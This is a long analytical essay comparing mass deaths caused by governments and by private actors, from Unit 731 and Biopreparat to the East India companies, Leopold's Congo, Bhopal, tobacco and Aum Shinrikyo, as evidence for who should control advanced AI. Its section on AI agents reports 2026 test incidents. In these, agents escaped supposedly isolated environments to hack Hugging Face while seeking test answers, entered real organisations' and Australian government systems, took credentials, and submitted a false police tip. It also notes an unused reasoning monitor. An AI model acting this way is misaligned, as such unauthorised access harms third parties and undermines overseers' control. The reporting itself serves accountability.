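
### Japanese and Soviet biological weapons

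Unit 731 of the Japanese army, under the doctor Shiro Ishii, worked near Harbin in occupied China from 1936 to 1945. Its staff infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases and dissected some of them alive. At least 3,000 prisoners died, according to one of the unit's officers. Japanese forces also dropped plague-infested fleas on Chinese cities and poisoned wells with cholera and typhoid. Estimates of the deaths outside the camp run from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, and are hard to narrow because these diseases also spread naturally in wartime.

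Biological weapons were hard to aim, and Japan's attacks during a 1942 campaign in Zhejiang province infected thousands of its own soldiers. After the war, the American government gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data. When the Soviet Union put twelve Japanese servicemen on trial in 1949, American officials dismissed the evidence as propaganda, though much of it was accurate.

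The United States ran its own biological weapons programme from 1943 until President Nixon ended it in November 1969. His advisers thought that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also thought it dangerous to develop a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Public pressure contributed too, because a nerve gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep the year before and Congress was holding hearings. Nixon needed no new law, and the army destroyed its stockpile within about three years. The programme was easy to end because the government had exclusive control of it, so Nixon had no companies to buy out and no private stocks to find.

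Even so, a CIA official disobeyed the order and kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people. The CIA found the poison in a storeroom in 1975, and a Senate committee made the episode public in hearings that September.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 made the ban international. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. Baruch had warned against such a veto in 1946.

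Soviet leaders began to expand their biological weapons programme almost as soon as they had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. By the late 1980s it had about 30,000 employees, and together with the army's laboratories it could produce anthrax, plague and smallpox by the ton. Much of the detail comes from Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992 and had reasons to make his story dramatic. But Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, had already described much of the programme, and a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas confirms that it was enormous.

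In April 1979 an accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Anthrax spores, possibly less than a gram of them, escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, reportedly because workers had failed to replace a filter. At least 66 people died. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away the hospital records. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to end the American programme, found the meat story plausible. He changed his mind in 1992, when he was able to visit and investigate. His team mapped where the victims had been on 2 April and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

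The treaty had little chance of stopping this. Alibek wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after touring their old facilities in December 1991. Nixon's renunciation was genuine, but nobody in Moscow could check it, so it gave the Soviet Union an opportunity but no reassurance. The 1946 committee had predicted this kind of suspicion for atomic weapons. The problem is worse for biological weapons because a factory can switch from vaccines to weapons with much of the same equipment, and there is no rare material like uranium to guard.

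Open governments also keep secrets, as the Manhattan Project and the plutonium injections show. But a reporter, a Senate committee and a presidential inquiry exposed American abuses while the same system of government was in power, though often decades late. Soviet citizens had no such means. The outside world learned about Biopreparat from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. An agreement that relies on each side's word therefore puts open governments at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to be caught breaking it.

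Inspection would reduce that disadvantage, but open governments have resisted it too. The 1946 report warned that Americans would resent inspectors prying into their industrial secrets as much as anyone else would. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of international negotiations, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and defence work without catching cheats. The convention still has no inspectors, and Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to outsiders.

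## What have companies and private groups done with similar power?

Private owners who ruled territory sometimes killed on the scale of the worst governments. Companies without territory have seldom killed large numbers of people on purpose, but tobacco alone killed more people in the twentieth century than any government in Rummel's count.

### Companies with armies

The Dutch East India Company, which began trading in 1602, was a business with shareholders. Its charter from the Dutch government gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia and let it build forts, hire soldiers, sign treaties and wage war. In 1621 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded the Banda Islands in what is now Indonesia. The islands were the world's only source of nutmeg, and the islanders kept selling it to English and other traders. Of about 15,000 inhabitants, perhaps 1,000 remained afterwards. Coen's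 men killed or enslaved many of the rest, and others starved or fled. The company then ran the nutmeg groves with slave labour. Its directors rebuked Coen for executing the islands' leaders but also paid him a bonus.

Competition, which people who favour private development often treat as a safeguard, was a motive for the killing on Banda, because the company wanted to shut out its rivals.

The British East India Company acquired far more territory. In 1765, after its army had defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. When the rains failed a few years later, the company kept collecting them. Estimates of the deaths in the famine of 1769–70 range from about 1 million to 10 million. The higher figure comes from a contemporary guess that a third of the population had died. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported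 that the company had used force to collect more tax in 1771 than in 1768. By the early 1800s the company's army had about 200,000 men, roughly twice as many as Britain's own.

Parliament eventually restrained the company, though the company's finances seem to have prompted this more than the famine did. In 1773 the company needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament attached conditions. Parliament added a supervisory board in 1784, and the Crown took over completely in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Famines continued under state rule. In 1876–78 at least 5 million people starved in British India while merchants exported grain and officials spent as little as they could on relief.

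### The Congo Free State

Leopold II, a constitutional monarch in Belgium, had absolute power over the Congo, which he never visited. In 1885 the other powers recognised him as sovereign of the territory, some 75 times the size of Belgium, and the Belgian parliament agreed on the understanding that it was his personal affair.

Leopold's agents and the companies that leased land from him forced villagers to collect wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until the men met their quotas, and burned villages that resisted. Officers wanted proof that soldiers had not wasted bullets on hunting, so the soldiers brought back a severed hand for each cartridge they used, and some cut hands from living people.

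Estimates of the population loss in Leopold's Congo range from about 1 million to 15 million. The best-known figure, 10 million, combines two weak sources. A Belgian commission guessed in 1919 that the population had halved since Europeans arrived, and a 1924 count found about 10 million people. Together they suggest an original population of 20 million, but nobody knows the actual number. The calculation also covers more than a decade after Leopold lost the colony, including the 1918 influenza, and it counts children who were never born as losses. Sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people, though hunger and flight made both diseases worse.

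The regime fell because of publicity. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping firm, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo but carried back mostly guns and ammunition, and concluded that nobody was paying the Congolese. Roger Casement, a British consul, confirmed the abuses in a 1904 report, and an international campaign followed. Belgium annexed the colony in 1908. Before the handover, Leopold had the colony's archives burned over eight days.

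### Were these private crimes?

Leopold's regime claimed the sole right to use force in its territory, so it was a state from the start, regardless of who owned it. The British East India Company became a state in Bengal. Rummel counted the Congo deaths as democide for the same reason. Libertarians can also argue that the companies got their monopolies from governments and would have been less dangerous as ordinary traders.

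This is partly true, but the owners and their officers did much on their own initiative. The East India Company's directors in London often opposed expensive conquests, and their officers in India went ahead anyway. King Leopold's ministers in Brussels had no say in the Congo. In both cases, private people made most of the decisions and took the profits.

The classification also matters less than it seems. If these regimes count as private, private rulers have a record of mass killing too. If they count as states, a private organisation can become a state by gaining enough power, and keeping a powerful technology away from governments would not prevent that. A company that alone controlled a superintelligence would be somewhat like the British company in Bengal, with a distant legislature that might or might not be able to hold it to account.

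### Dangerous plants and products

Most companies have never had an army, and the deaths they cause are usually side effects of profitable work. On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths. Amnesty International estimated that 7,000 to 10,000 people died within three days, and thousands more died later. The Indian government counted more than 550,000 injuries.

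Several safety systems at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal were out of order on the night of the 1984 gas leak, and managers had switched off a refrigeration unit to save money. The company blamed sabotage by an employee, but sabotage would not explain why the safety systems were not working. It settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, or less than $1,000 for each injured person. An Indian court convicted several local managers of negligence in 2010. Union Carbide's chief executive, Warren Anderson, left India on bail a few days after the disaster and never stood trial.

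General Motors and its partners began selling leaded petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and alcohol would also have stopped the knocking. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died the next year. For about the next four decades, the industry paid for most of the research on whether lead in fuel was safe. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The UN's environment agency estimates, very roughly, that ending its use prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year.

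Tobacco is the largest case. The World Health Organization attributes about 100 million deaths in the twentieth century to it. In 1953, after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. In the campaign that followed, the companies told the public for decades that the science was unsettled. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had knowingly deceived smokers about the dangers.

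Private companies were not responsible for all of those deaths, though. France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union ran state tobacco monopolies for much of the century, and the Chinese government still owns the world's largest cigarette maker. Smokers also bought the cigarettes themselves, unlike the people of Bhopal, who had no choice about the gas. But many began smoking as teenagers, and nicotine is addictive.

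The Atlantic slave trade, run mostly by private merchants, shows how deadly indifference can be even when deaths cost the merchants money. Historians who compiled the shipping records estimate that traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships and that 1.8 million of them, about one in seven, died before landing. Merchants accepted the financial losses from these deaths as a cost of business.

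A company that kills its customers without meaning to is far less blameworthy than a government that decides to kill a population. But someone deciding who should hold a dangerous technology also needs to know how many people are likely to die. A one in a hundred chance of a million deaths is equally bad whether the deaths would be deliberate or caused by the failure of a cheap valve.

Intent is still relevant to risk. People who mean to kill will try again when they fail and look for ways around each safeguard, whereas a company will usually stop once fines and lawsuits cost more than the product earns. That took decades with lead and tobacco, which would be too slow for a technology that could kill millions of people in one accident.

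The same rule should apply to government and private control. If officials' recklessness counts against governments, as it did for Rummel, then a company's recklessness should probably count against private control.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, is the best test so far of what a private group can do when it wants to kill large numbers of people. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, trained scientists, and assets that some estimates put as high as a billion dollars. Its status as a religious organisation discouraged the police from looking closely.

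The cult first tried biological weapons, attempting several attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s. As far as anyone knows, these killed nobody. In June 1994 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway at rush hour, killing 13 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospital.

Aum's crimes were terrible, but they fell short of the apocalyptic war Asahara had hoped to bring on. Unlike Soviet weapons scientists, who had official protection, Aum's had to hide from the police. They also had few people to correct their mistakes and worked under a leader who punished doubt. Some writers expect better technology to remove such obstacles for small groups.

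Luck also kept the toll down. The cult rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and a better-prepared attack could have killed many more people. The police had missed a chance to stop the cult after the Matsumoto attack, when they treated a local man as the main suspect even though the gas had left his wife in a coma. But two days after the subway attack, some 2,500 officers raided the cult's buildings and ended its programme. A private group that starts killing usually faces a much stronger government, but people often have nobody to turn to when the government itself is doing the killing.

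### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began burning the villages of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

The mission also examined Facebook, which was effectively the internet for most people in Myanmar. It concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for spreading hatred and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. Reuters reported the same year that only two of the people reviewing posts for the company in early 2015 could speak Burmese. Activists had been warning Facebook since 2013. According to *The New York Times*, as many as 700 military personnel worked on a secret operation that used fake accounts and entertainment pages to spread propaganda against the Rohingya.

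Facebook commissioned an inquiry from a consultancy, BSR, and accepted its finding that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. In 2022, Amnesty International argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hateful posts because such posts kept people on the site, and that the company had therefore contributed substantially to the atrocities.

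No one knows how much the posts added to the killing, and the UN mission asked for an independent study of the question. Soldiers did most of the killing, on orders from commanders who would have had guns and radios without Facebook, so the platform may have mattered more for public support than for the death toll. The case doesn't clearly support either side of the argument, because an army committed the crime, and a private company that profited from its audience either failed to notice or did not care enough to hire more people who could read the posts.

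### AI agents on other people's systems

Evidence about private control of advanced AI itself is very recent. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computers without permission. An agent is an AI program that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a multi-step task without a person approving each step.

The most serious case came from OpenAI. In July it was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. They were searching for answers to the test, which contained 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved. Some agents wrote that the hacking was unethical and took no part. The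 others ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

An OpenAI team had seen agents passing messages and reaching the internet as early as late May. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

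OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic initially judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it described them as both, and listed the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task among the causes.

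Other cases involved governments' own websites. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government sites in June. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), a model retrieved internal files and credentials, but no patient records, at one agency, and OpenAI first told the authorities through a general email address. Claude sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating examples of tasks on random web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

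| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | 20 July | By 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of them |
| Australian government sites (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

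These delays are much shorter than the decades for which governments hid Kyshtym or the plutonium injections, but they are still long for a technology that works in minutes. The Philadelphia police called the delay in their case unacceptable, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The harm so far has been small, and nobody has died. Most of the hacking took place in tests where the companies had removed their usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software of its public product. Still, dangerous models exist inside a company before the public sees them, and the companies had protected their internal tests less carefully than their products.

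The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, had similar problems when it gave agents live internet access during a test in July without telling them how they could use it. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

The companies did more than the law seems to have required. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic stopped some tests and training for weeks, and later cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. It also signed an agreement to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff and to let employees share confidential information, which a tobacco company of the 1950s would not have done. Anthropic announced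 the agreement in September.

But most of this restraint came after an incident, and outsiders exposed some of the incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Reuters also quoted employees who had known for weeks. Since the companies' reports cover only what they found and chose to publish, the number of incidents could be higher.

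Competition limits how much any one company will slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both developers had slowed some of their work but neither was stopping. Anthropic says it can slow its own work alone, but that slowing the whole field would require industry and government to act together.

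## Do the death tolls allow a fair comparison of states and private parties?

The death tolls allow only a partly fair comparison. States killed far more people in the twentieth century than private parties did, but they also had most of the soldiers, weapons and prisons. A handful of governments did most of the killing, so an average over all states is a poor guide to any one of them.

### The capacity objection

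States may have killed more people mainly because they could. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. In some period, states commit 97 percent of the killing and private parties commit 3 percent, so states kill about 32 times as many people. But states also hold 95 percent of the capacity to kill, meaning soldiers, weapons, prisons and control over food, while private parties hold 5 percent. Dividing each side's share of the killing by its share of the capacity gives:

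(97 ÷ 95) ÷ (3 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.7

In this example, states are only 1.7 times as deadly as private parties per unit of capacity. If states held 99 percent of the capacity, private parties would be about three times as deadly as states by the same measure. Nobody can measure capacity precisely enough to tell which case is right.

The psychologist Robert Epstein, in *Book Review*, puts war-related deaths in the twentieth century at more than 175 million and deaths from conflicts between individuals at 8 million, a ratio of about 22 to 1. But rebels did some of the killing in those wars, and 8 million is a low estimate for a century of murders.

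There is some evidence that states are not unusually willing to kill. In the Uppsala data, rebel groups were on the whole more violent toward civilians than governments were between 1989 and 2004, although most rebels had far fewer troops and weapons. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, studied 73 earlier societies, from small bands to empires, and scored each from 1 to 8 by how many kinds of enemy it usually killed, counting infants, children, younger adults and older adults of each sex separately. Large, centralised societies scored about the same as small ones. In 33 of the 73, warriors at least sometimes killed people of every age and both sexes.

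Basava concludes that states can destroy more in absolute terms but are not necessarily more ruthless. But the study leaves out wars between nation-states from 1914 onward. It also concerns the treatment of foreign enemies, so it can't show whether Stalin's government was unusually willing to kill its own citizens.

A person who distrusts states can accept all this and reply that capacity is the problem. The number of people a government is likely to kill depends on its capacity as well as its willingness, and a powerful technology adds to its capacity. According to Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath*, for example, chimpanzees are over 150 times more likely than humans to start a fight with their own kind, yet humans have a high rate of violent death for a mammal because human attacks so often kill.

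This reply is right about the size of the danger, but it applies to private parties too. Suppose the invented example involves 100 deaths and 100 units of capacity, and a new technology adds 20 units. At the same rates of killing, the technology would cause about 20 more deaths if governments held it and 12 more if private parties did, so the choice of holder matters, but by a factor of 1.7 rather than 32.

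The calculation assumes that the rate of killing stays the same as capacity grows, which may be wrong. *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* (Oka, Kissel and colleagues, 2017) compared 430 conflicts and found that doubling the number of fighters multiplied deaths by about 2.3, probably because large wars destroy food supplies and public health services as well as armies. A government or company that gains a decisive advantage over everyone else may also become more willing to kill, since nobody can stop or punish it.

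### Life without strong states

Defenders of government control can also argue that life was worse without strong states. Hobbes could only guess at how people lived without a state, but researchers now have evidence from skeletons and anthropologists' records.

In *A History of Violence*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) compared stateless societies with modern ones. Violence caused a little over 15 percent of deaths on average in 20 archaeological samples, compared with about 3 percent worldwide in the twentieth century, even including genocides and man-made famines. In 27 stateless societies studied by anthropologists, war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year. The world's rate in the twentieth century was about 60, and even Germany's was only about 135.

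Pinker credits the rise of states for most of the difference. In his account, early rulers suppressed feuds among their subjects to avoid a loss to themselves rather than out of kindness, much as a farmer stops cattle from killing one another.

Thomson and Halstead's *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?* (2023) found Pinker's figures much too high for people who lived before farming. Many of his samples came from farmers, and some of the hunter-gatherers were a poor guide to prehistory. For example, his source attributed 30 percent of deaths among the Ache of Paraguay to warfare, but loggers with guns had killed most of those victims. Thomson and Halstead kept only eight observed societies that plausibly resembled prehistoric ones, and added a much larger collection of skeletons.

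| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 stateless societies (war only) | 524 | Pinker |
| Small-scale subsistence farmers | 595 | Thomson and Halstead |
| Early farmers without states (skeletons) | 277 | Thomson and Halstead |
| Observed hunter-gatherers | 124 | Thomson and Halstead |
| People before farming (skeletons) | 103 | Thomson and Halstead |
| The world, twentieth century | 75 | Thomson and Halstead |
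| The world, 2000–2019 | 8 | Thomson and Halstead |

By these estimates, hunter-gatherers died violently about 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as people in the twentieth century. Better medicine could account for that gap, because modern doctors save many people whose wounds would once have killed them. Thomson and Halstead stress that the data are very weak. More than half of the skeletons come from California, three of the eight observed societies lived in northern Australia, and the conversion from damaged bones to death rates involved a good deal of guesswork.

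In response, Pinker (2022) pointed out in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence* that his claim was about stateless societies in general, not hunter-gatherers in particular. This is a fair defence, since stateless farmers had rates of violence roughly four to eight times those of the twentieth century. A critic writing for FEE, an American libertarian foundation, objects that Pinker mostly compares stateless peoples with modern states. If the first states were as violent as the tribes around them, something that came later must have made people safer. Pinker (2013) says in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* that tribal societies probably lost people in war at five times the rate of early states, but the evidence for early states is thin.

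Population size creates a different difficulty. A village of 300 people can send 100 of them to fight, while a country of 10 million may have an army of only 50,000. The village has committed a third of its people and the country half of one percent, but the villagers may be no more warlike. Oka and colleagues tested this on 295 societies by fitting the equation

*W* = *K* × *P*^*X*

where *P* is a society's population, *W* is the number of people who take part in its wars, and *K* and *X* are constants that they estimated from the data. For all the societies together, *X* was 0.86, so a society with ten times the population had a war group only about seven times as large. After allowing for size, they found no significant difference between small societies and modern states that were at war or had conscription. Nor did they find one in how deadly the fighting was.

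The first of these tests covered only 18 small societies and the second only 21 small-scale conflicts, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Population may also be a proxy for other causes. Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* reports an objection to an earlier paper of this kind, that India's death rate in the Second World War was near zero because India was thousands of miles from the main fighting, not because of its large population.

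Even if Oka and colleagues have correctly explained why the risk of violent death is lower in large societies, the lower risk is still real. They agree that it falls as populations grow, and a person choosing where to live would care about that risk. Their result does weaken the claim that states made people more peaceable.

So some government is probably much safer than none, at least for people who farm. But that doesn't mean more government power is always safer. Courts and police forces brought murder rates down long before computers existed, and a state can keep its courts and police without having exclusive use of AI.

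The historical figures suggest that strong states brought a danger of their own. GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?* (2015) combined estimates of Europe's murder rate with a list of the hundred deadliest wars and atrocities since antiquity. Murders in Europe fell from about 41 per 100,000 people a year in the fifteenth century to about 3 in the eighteenth. The worldwide toll of the largest atrocities rose over a longer period, from about 21 per 100,000 a year in the fifteenth century to 81 in the twentieth. The post suggests that violence may have shifted from individuals to regimes, and that it likely, but not certainly, declined overall.

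The rise was not steady. By the same estimates, the thirteenth century, the time of Genghis Khan, and the seventeenth, when China's Ming dynasty fell, were deadlier than the twentieth. Matthew White, who compiled the list of atrocities, concluded that "Chaos is deadlier than tyranny" because more of the hundred episodes resulted from authority breaking down than from rulers exercising it. But counting episodes gives a small civil war the same weight as Mao's rule. Pinker quotes White with approval but adds that tyrannies also kill enormous numbers of people. He thinks the least bad system is liberal democracy, with a government just strong enough to stop citizens from killing one another.

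### A few regimes and most of the deaths

Rummel collected estimates for 219 regimes and armed groups. Fifteen of them killed more than 151 million of the almost 170 million people in his count, or about 89 percent. With Ellman's much lower figure for the Soviet Union, the share is still a little over 80 percent. The average is about 780,000 deaths across all 219, but under 100,000 without those fifteen. Judging a government by the overall average is therefore too harsh on most governments and far too lenient on the worst.

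Forecasting is even harder, because one event can kill more people than all earlier ones combined. As with nuclear war, the average toll can be high even if a long period passes without such an event.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined this problem using 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They included the killings under Stalin and Mao. The largest conflicts roughly followed a power law, a pattern in which the chance of a death toll greater than *x* falls in proportion to *x* raised to some power:

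P(toll > *x*) ∝ *x*^(−α)

Cirillo and Taleb estimate α at about 0.67, so a conflict ten times as deadly is only about five times as rare. When α is below 1, the average of a pure power law is infinite, because ever larger and rarer events keep adding to it. A war's death toll can't exceed the world's population, so they capped it there and recalculated the average. With every toll adjusted to the population of 2015, the average for conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people was 37 million deaths, more than double the 18 million average of the recorded tolls.

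The result does not seem to depend on poor records. Cirillo and Taleb randomly deleted up to a tenth of the large conflicts, 100,000 times, and α stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of the trials. The 37 million figure is less certain, because it depends on the same pattern holding for wars far larger than any in history. The worst conflict in their data killed 19 percent of the world's people, and nobody can check whether the formula holds for larger conflicts.

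They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came about 93 years apart on average, though the gaps varied widely. They argue that too few decades have passed since the last one to show whether the world has become more peaceful.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion about wars between states in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?*, he thought that chance alone separates a small war from a huge one. Leaders hate to lose, so they take a series of steps that each look reasonable at the time but occasionally end in catastrophe. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he put the historical average at one or two big wars a century, so a few quiet decades are unremarkable.

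Critics disputed both parts of his argument. A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, called his case for an unchanging pattern of war sizes weak, because he had only failed to detect a difference between earlier and later wars. With so few big wars to compare, the test could easily miss a real change. Pinker objected that some conflicts are much more likely to escalate than others. In National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike*, he said that firing cruise missiles into Sudan in 1998 carried far less risk than invading Iraq in 2003.

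Pinker's objection is even stronger for mass killing by governments. A war can grow because each side responds to the other, but no such process turns an ordinary government into the Khmer Rouge. Studies of regime type have identified conditions that make mass killing more likely, so the worst regimes differed from others in more than luck. Still, these studies can't be used to predict how bad the next such regime will be.

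Skewed tolls should also make people cautious about the private record. Private parties have seldom held enough power to kill millions on purpose, and one exception can change the total. Counting Leopold's Congo as private would more than double Epstein's figure of 8 million, using the best-known estimate of 10 million deaths, although some of the victims died before 1900. AI companies have had powerful models for only a few years, so their small death toll so far is nearly worthless as evidence about rare disasters, even setting aside dangers that have no precedent.

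### Which governments should count?

Estimating a risk from history requires choosing a reference class, the group of past cases that seem most like the present one. This choice can determine whether the estimate is alarming or reassuring.

| Reference class | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All governments, 1900–87 | About 15 of the 432 on Rummel's list killed a million or more unarmed people | Puts Nazi Germany and Denmark in one group |
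| Democracies | None killed a million; about 2 million deaths in total, nearly all of foreigners in wartime | Few cases, and a democracy may not last |
| Governments that alone held a decisive new weapon | The United States destroyed two cities in 1945, then did not use the bomb again during its monopoly | Very few cases |

On the first line, about 3.5 percent of governments became mass killers on the largest scale. Someone who knew nothing else about a government might start from that figure, but we usually know much more and have no reason to ignore it.

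The democratic record is much better, especially for citizens. Rummel adds that about 90 percent of the citizens whom democracies killed died under governments that he considered only marginally democratic, in Spain, India and Peru. But a small group of democracies could avoid killing a million people by luck. If the list contained, hypothetically, 100 democracies and none had killed that many, the true risk for each could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that risk such a record would occur about one time in twenty. The case for trusting democracies therefore rests less on the absence of killings on that scale than on the smaller killings, which are much more numerous and also become rarer in full democracies.

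Neither group closely resembles a government with exclusive use of a decisive technology. The closest match is the United States between 1945 and 1949, which used the atomic bomb almost at once and then did not use it again during its monopoly. A single case can't show whether use or restraint is more typical.

Looser comparisons don't settle the question either. European armies used machine guns against Africans who had none, and Japan used plague against Chinese civilians. But Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War that the Allies lacked, and never used them in battle, partly because its leaders wrongly believed the Allies had them too. In these cases governments mostly used a one-sided advantage when they were sure they had one, and foreigners suffered most.

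The right comparison class also depends on what the government would do. If it would set safety rules or issue licences, present-day democracies are a reasonable guide, since they already have roughly the powers it would need. If only the government would use the technology, the few one-sided cases are more relevant, though they give a much less precise answer.

Private parties, like states, should be compared with precedents that held similar power. Comparing an AI company with ordinary companies, but its government with Stalin's, decides the result before any deaths are counted. If a government controlling AI would hold overwhelming power, so would a company controlling it, and the closest private precedents would be the East India companies and Leopold's Congo.

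## Does the case change if small groups become able to kill millions?

The case does change, because private groups such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo have killed relatively few people but lacked the means to kill more. If a group like that could one day kill a hundred million, past death tolls would be a poor guide to whom to fear most. But a government strong enough to stop every such group could also do enormous harm, so the threat would not by itself justify giving governments much more power.

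### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than care.

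Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and each person he told might have talked. If the American government had closed the physics departments, some of the dismissed students would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. The government could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs, and a few would have blown up cities for revenge, for ransom or out of curiosity.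 Governments would then have searched homes, paid informers and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, as opposed to a pessimistic one in which law and order collapse.

Bostrom's more general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that police can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have many different motives, and a few of them, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

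His threshold for devastation is very high. The event must be at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, now more than 1.2 billion, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (type 1) | Small groups can cause mass destruction, and some want to | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
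| Safe first strike (type 2a) | Powerful actors, usually states, gain by attacking first | An authority that can restrain states |
| Worse global warming (type 2b) | Vast numbers of people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Rules that every country enforces |
| Surprising strangelets (type 0) | A physics experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone shares it |

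Only "easy nukes" is mainly about small groups. In "safe first strike," states are the danger, so someone who distrusts governments could readily accept that part of the hypothesis.

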